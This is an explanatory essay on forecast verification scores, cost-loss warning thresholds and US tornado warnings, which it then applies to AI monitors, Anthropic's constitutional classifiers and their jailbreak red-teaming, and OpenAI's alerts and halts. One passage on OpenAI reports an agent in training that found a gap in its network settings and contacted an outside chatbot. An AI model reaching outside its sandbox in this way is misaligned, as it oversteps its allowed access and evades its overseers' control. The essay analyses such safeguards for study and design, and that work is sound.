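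The choice of reconstruction also changed the rankings. The machine-learned systems clearly beat the physics-based one when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction on which developers had fine-tuned those systems. The results were mixed with the other reconstruction. A model trained on that one showed the opposite pattern. The researchers therefore also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, which none of the systems had trained on directly. The machine-learned systems again did better on record temperatures, by 7% to 19%.

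Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software, use automatic tests to decide whether an answer is right. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

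These two faults make each other worse. Suppose faulty tests reject every independently written solution to 10% of the problems. A model that solved every problem independently would score 90%, while a model that had memorised the original fixes could score 100%, because the tests accept those. Near the top of the scale, a higher score would then indicate memorisation rather than skill.

### How many times did nothing happen?

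Finley's count of 2,680 correct negatives depended on how he divided the country and the day. If he had split each of his 18 districts into four, he would have had roughly four times as many, without forecasting any differently.

Modern tornado warnings have no such grid. A forecaster can issue one at any moment for any area, and nobody issues forecasts of "no tornado". The number of correct negatives is therefore undefined, and the threat score remains popular because it doesn't need that number. Forecasters can calculate it from two figures that they already have:

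1/threat score = 1/hit rate + 1/precision − 1.

Researchers have suggested ways to fill the empty box. One is to count a forecast every ten minutes while radar shows tall storm clouds. Another, which Harold Brooks used in 2004, is to leave out the easy cases and assume that a tornado occurs in one of every ten difficult ones. The choice matters for some scores more than others. Suppose forecasters catch 75 of 100 tornadoes and raise 225 false alarms:

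| Correct negatives | Threat score | Heidke score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 (Brooks's assumption) | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.23 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

As the number of correct negatives grows, the Peirce score approaches the hit rate, the Heidke score approaches F1, and Gilbert's corrected ratio approaches the threat score. When cases without an event are almost unlimited, random warnings rarely succeed, so there are few chance hits to subtract. This is a better reason to use the threat score than convenience.

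AI monitors raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whether a "case" is one action, one run or one user. Suppose a monitor catches half of all bad actions and flags one harmless action in 1,000, at random. A run has 200 actions, a bad run contains five bad ones, and each user has 20 runs, at most one of them bad. A run or user counts as flagged if any of its actions is:

| Unit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce score |
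|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Run | 97% | 18% | 0.79 |
| User | 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

The monitor and its flags are the same in every row, but it seems to rarely raise a false alarm if you read only the first row and seems useless if you read only the last. If false alarms tended to cluster in a few runs, the second and third rows would look better.

The base rate also depends on the unit. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users in a week. A rate per message therefore can't be compared directly with a rate per user. The same is true of two monitors' false-alarm rates if one is per action and the other is per run. The most useful unit is usually the one that people will act on, which is the action if an alarm blocks a command and the user if it closes an account.

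## Setting the threshold for a warning

Each yes-or-no score has its own best threshold for a warning, but none of these thresholds depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. William Nichols pointed out in 1890 that a tornado warning can be justified even when a tornado probably won't occur, because an unexpected tornado does so much more harm than a needless precaution. By that standard, Finley's 72 false alarms in 100 warnings don't show that he warned too often.

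By Peirce's profit formula of 1884, Finley's warnings gained 28s − 72f in total, where s is what each hit saves and f is what each false alarm costs. As a group, they were worth issuing if a hit saved more than about 2.6 times what a false alarm cost. But a group of warnings can be profitable even if some of them weren't worth issuing, so forecasters also need a rule for deciding whether to issue each one.

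### The cost-loss rule

Take a fruit grower who can cover an orchard with netting for $200 and would lose $10,000 if hail hit the uncovered trees. If the chance of hail is q, leaving the trees uncovered costs $10,000 × q on average, and covering them costs $200 whatever the weather. Covering is cheaper if q is above 2%. In general, someone should act when

q > C/L,

where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent. Meteorologists call C/L the cost-loss ratio. A grower whose netting cost $3,000 should wait for a 30% chance, so no single threshold for hail warnings suits both growers.

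L covers only the loss that the action prevents. If the netting saved half the crop, the first grower's threshold would double to 4%.

In 1993 Murphy distinguished the quality of forecasts, which is how closely they correspond to the weather, from their value, which is what people gain by using them. Two growers can get very different value from the same forecasts. In the hail example from the start, the service warned on 65 days out of 1,000 and caught 16 of the 20 hailstorms. These are the total costs for five growers who would each lose $10,000 in an unprotected storm:

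| Cost of covering the trees | Cost-loss ratio | Cheapest policy without forecasts | Following the warnings | Perfect forecasts | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.2% | $20,000 (always cover) | $41,300 | $400 | −1.09 |
| $50 | 0.5% | $50,000 (always cover) | $43,250 | $1,000 | 0.14 |
| $200 | 2% | $200,000 (always or never) | $53,000 | $4,000 | **0.75** |
| $1,000 | 10% | $200,000 (never cover) | $105,000 | $20,000 | 0.53 |
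| $3,000 | 30% | $200,000 (never cover) | $235,000 | $60,000 | −0.25 |

The last column is the saving from the warnings divided by the saving from perfect forecasts. Its highest value, 0.75, is the service's Peirce score. To see why, let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the base rate. For a grower whose cost-loss ratio is at or above the base rate, the share works out as

H − F × [C/(L − C)] × [(1 − p)/p].

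When C/L equals p, the two brackets cancel and leave H − F, which is the Peirce score. When C/L is higher, their product is greater than 1 and the share is smaller. For a grower whose ratio is at or below the base rate, the share is

(1 − F) − (1 − H) × [(L − C)/C] × [p/(1 − p)],

which also equals H − F when C/L equals p and shrinks as the ratio falls. The Peirce score is therefore the greatest value that anyone can get from a set of warnings, and only a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate gets it.

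Growers with ratios below 0.43% or above 24.6% would do better to ignore this service. Those limits are the chances of hail on a day without a warning (4/935) and on a day with one (16/65, the precision). If the service published probabilities, each grower could set their own threshold.

### Skill and threshold in US tornado warnings

A weather service that starts catching more tornadoes may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be warning more readily. In 2004 Harold Brooks used signal detection theory to distinguish these two explanations, and *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) extended the analysis to 2016.

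The model treats the forecaster's evidence as a single number, which tends to be higher before a tornado than at other times. The values before tornadoes and at other times form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures skill. The forecaster warns whenever the number passes a threshold. Better radar moves the curves farther apart, while lowering the threshold leaves them in place and produces more hits and more false alarms.

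Forecasters warned of about a quarter of tornadoes before they began in 1986, and more than 70% by 2003. Brooks and Correia attribute the rise to both better skill and a lower threshold for issuing warnings. Skill improved from the early 1990s, probably because of a new national radar network. In the late 1990s the main change was a lower threshold, and in the early 2000s skill improved again. Lowering the threshold greatly increased detection but barely changed the false-alarm ratio, which was already high because storms without tornadoes are so much more common than storms with them.

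Then detection fell. These shares come from their annual figures:

| | Warned before the tornado began | Warned while it was in progress | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 7.7% | 66.1% |
| 2003 | 71.6% | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| 2008–2011 average | 65.8% | 9.0% | 25.2% |
| 2013–2016 average | 50.6% | 12.5% | 36.8% |

Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had raised their threshold, not become less skilful. From 2012, detection and false alarms both fell, while d′ stayed about the same. The change followed calls to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Quieter weather doesn't explain the change, because earlier research had found that misses and false alarms were both more common outside big outbreaks, and false alarms had fallen. Forecasters had faced no similar pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, which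 hardly changed in 2012.

The model relies on Brooks's assumption that one difficult case in ten produces a tornado. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, questioned that assumption. The objection matters less for the change in 2012 because the threat score, which doesn't depend on the assumption, also stayed about the same. Besides changing the threshold, forecasters began issuing many warnings for 30 minutes instead of 45, which Brooks and Correia think contributed to the fall in advance detection.

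The model gives a rough estimate of the higher threshold's effects. Suppose d′ stayed at 1.2 and forecasters faced 1,000 difficult cases, 100 of them tornadoes. Raising the threshold enough to cut the number of tornadoes warned of in advance from 66 to 51 would also cut false alarms from about 194 to 108, and the false-alarm ratio from 75% to 68%. Forecasters would avoid about six false alarms for each additional tornado they failed to warn of in advance.

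That is a good trade if such a miss does less harm than six false alarms. Brooks and Correia write that "we know of no work to estimate those costs". Detection fell mainly for weak tornadoes, which is a point in favour of the change.

### Official targets

The National Weather Service has official targets for the hit rate, the false-alarm ratio and lead time (how long before a tornado the warning comes). Until October 2007 it counted a warning issued during a tornado as a hit, so a system that warned of every tornado only after it had formed would have had a perfect hit rate.

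The official lead time was also misleading. *The Tornado Warning Process*, a review of research on these warnings, reports that the average rose from about 5 minutes in 1986 to 13 minutes in 2004. The official average counted every tornado without an advance warning as zero minutes, so it rose as more tornadoes were warned in advance, even though the warnings weren't coming any earlier. Among tornadoes that did get an advance warning, Brooks and Correia found an average lead time of 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend. Multiplying 18.8 by the share of tornadoes warned in advance gives 4.9 minutes for 1986 and 12.9 for 2004, close to the official figures.

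A service with separate targets for detection and false alarms can meet either one by moving the threshold, but this worsens its performance on the other. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the two targets together. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, add that the official measures ignore a tornado's intensity. Missing a tornado that destroys a town therefore counts the same as missing one that crosses an empty field.

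In 2016, the last year in Brooks and Correia's record, forecasters warned of 50% of tornadoes in advance and another 14% while they were in progress. In slides presented at a verification workshop, Brooks (2020) treats 2012 to 2019 as a single period.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The pressure to reduce false alarms came partly from a fear that people would stop responding. If they do, a false alarm costs more than the time people waste sheltering, because it weakens later warnings too. Suppose each false alarm does the grower with $200 netting another $300 of harm in this way. The threshold becomes

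(C + 300)/(L + 300) = 500/10,300,

or just under 5% instead of 2%.

The strongest evidence that false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings comes from casualties. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. They concluded that the Weather Service probably couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. However, casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

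Survey results conflict. Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in US counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. But the actual ratio didn't predict how many false alarms people thought there had been, which makes the effect harder to explain. Ripberger and colleagues reported the same year that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

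Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter. The researchers judged that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated. Surveys rely on what people say they do, so they can't settle the question. False alarms probably reduce responses somewhat, but the evidence is too mixed to determine how much weight a false alarm should get in a cost-loss calculation.

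### Anthropic's classifiers

AI developers also have to choose thresholds for their safeguards. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models that check users' requests and its Claude models' replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They stop the exchange if a harmfulness score passes a threshold. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

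*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of harmful questions. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

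The second version refused over 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million requests. Nearly all of these were presumably false alarms, since very few people ask for help with such weapons. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the first version, so a reader who combined that result with the second version's low refusal rate would overestimate how well either version balanced misses against false alarms.

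A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Cunningham and colleagues handled the threshold well when they compared earlier designs. They set the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then asked people to attack each system. With false alarms held about equal, a system that withstands more attacks is better at recognising them and is not just quicker to refuse. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five target questions:

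| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads requests and replies together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reading requests and replies together makes the system substantially more robust. This is plausible, because some harmful replies look innocent without the request. But the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and the discoveries were independent, the second would do at least this well by chance about one time in four.

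The third system has two classifiers, each with its own threshold. The first uses little computing and sends about 10% of traffic to the second, which is more accurate and is the only one that can refuse a request. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold based on its detection rate, so that it would flag the vast majority of known attacks. The cost-loss rule supports acting on much weaker evidence at the first stage, because a false alarm there uses a little extra computing, while one at the second stage denies a user an answer.

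### OpenAI's alarms and halts

OpenAI uses thresholds to decide when to interrupt a model's work. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it calls the security team and stops the job automatically.

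An incident on 20 September shows why the automatic stop matters. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours.

Delay also changes the cost-loss calculation, because the later a halt comes, the less loss it can prevent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers who use its models, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping a request doesn't undo it. If the damage is done and no more would follow, a halt prevents no loss, so it isn't worth any cost.

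OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system described in its *Control Room*. Output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI then accepts a halt without any evidence of misbehaviour, which makes sense only if it considers unsupervised output much worse than lost research time.

The monitor either raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the level of risk, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). As with Anthropic's two stages, the less disruptive response can have a lower threshold. But an alert is useful only if someone takes it seriously. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent to run a check that sends potentially dangerous actions back to them for approval. If nearly all of those actions are harmless, staff may start approving them without looking, as people may come to ignore tornado warnings.

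False halts probably harm customers more than they harm OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's guide says there is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so a false alarm late in a long task could waste hours of work. That is a reason to require stronger evidence before halting customers' tasks, unless those tasks could also do more damage.

### Costs that nobody states

No developer appears to have published how it weighed false alarms against misses when setting its threshold. Sharma and colleagues want few false alarms to avoid frustrating legitimate users, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the earlier refusal rate and computing costs limited the system's practical use. These are good reasons to care about false alarms, but they don't explain why 0.1% of conversations is the right share to refuse. OpenAI has said that its new monitoring takes about 20% more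 computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI would need that computing to run the monitor even if there were never a false alarm.

Developers could be more explicit, without assigning a monetary value to a catastrophe, by stating how many extra false alarms they would accept to stop one more dangerous case. Suppose lowering a classifier's threshold raised the share of conversations it refuses from 0.05% to 0.38% and stopped one more dangerous conversation in every ten million. The developer would be refusing 33,000 more conversations to stop that one. Many people would accept this if the dangerous conversation gave someone real help with a weapon capable of killing thousands, but almost nobody would if it repeated what is in a textbook.

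The developer would have to estimate the number of dangerous conversations, which is hard when they are so rare. But choosing a threshold without an estimate still means weighing the harm of those conversations against the harm of refusals. A developer that could stop one more dangerous conversation by accepting 33,000 refusals, and decides not to, is treating that conversation as less harmful than the refusals combined.

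Unlike the fruit grower, who pays for the netting and keeps the crop, a developer bears only some of the losses from its classifier's errors. When a classifier wrongly blocks a chemistry student's question, the student loses an answer and the developer may lose a customer. When it misses someone building a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have never used the model. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore tend to set the threshold too high, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done so unless it publishes the losses it assumed.
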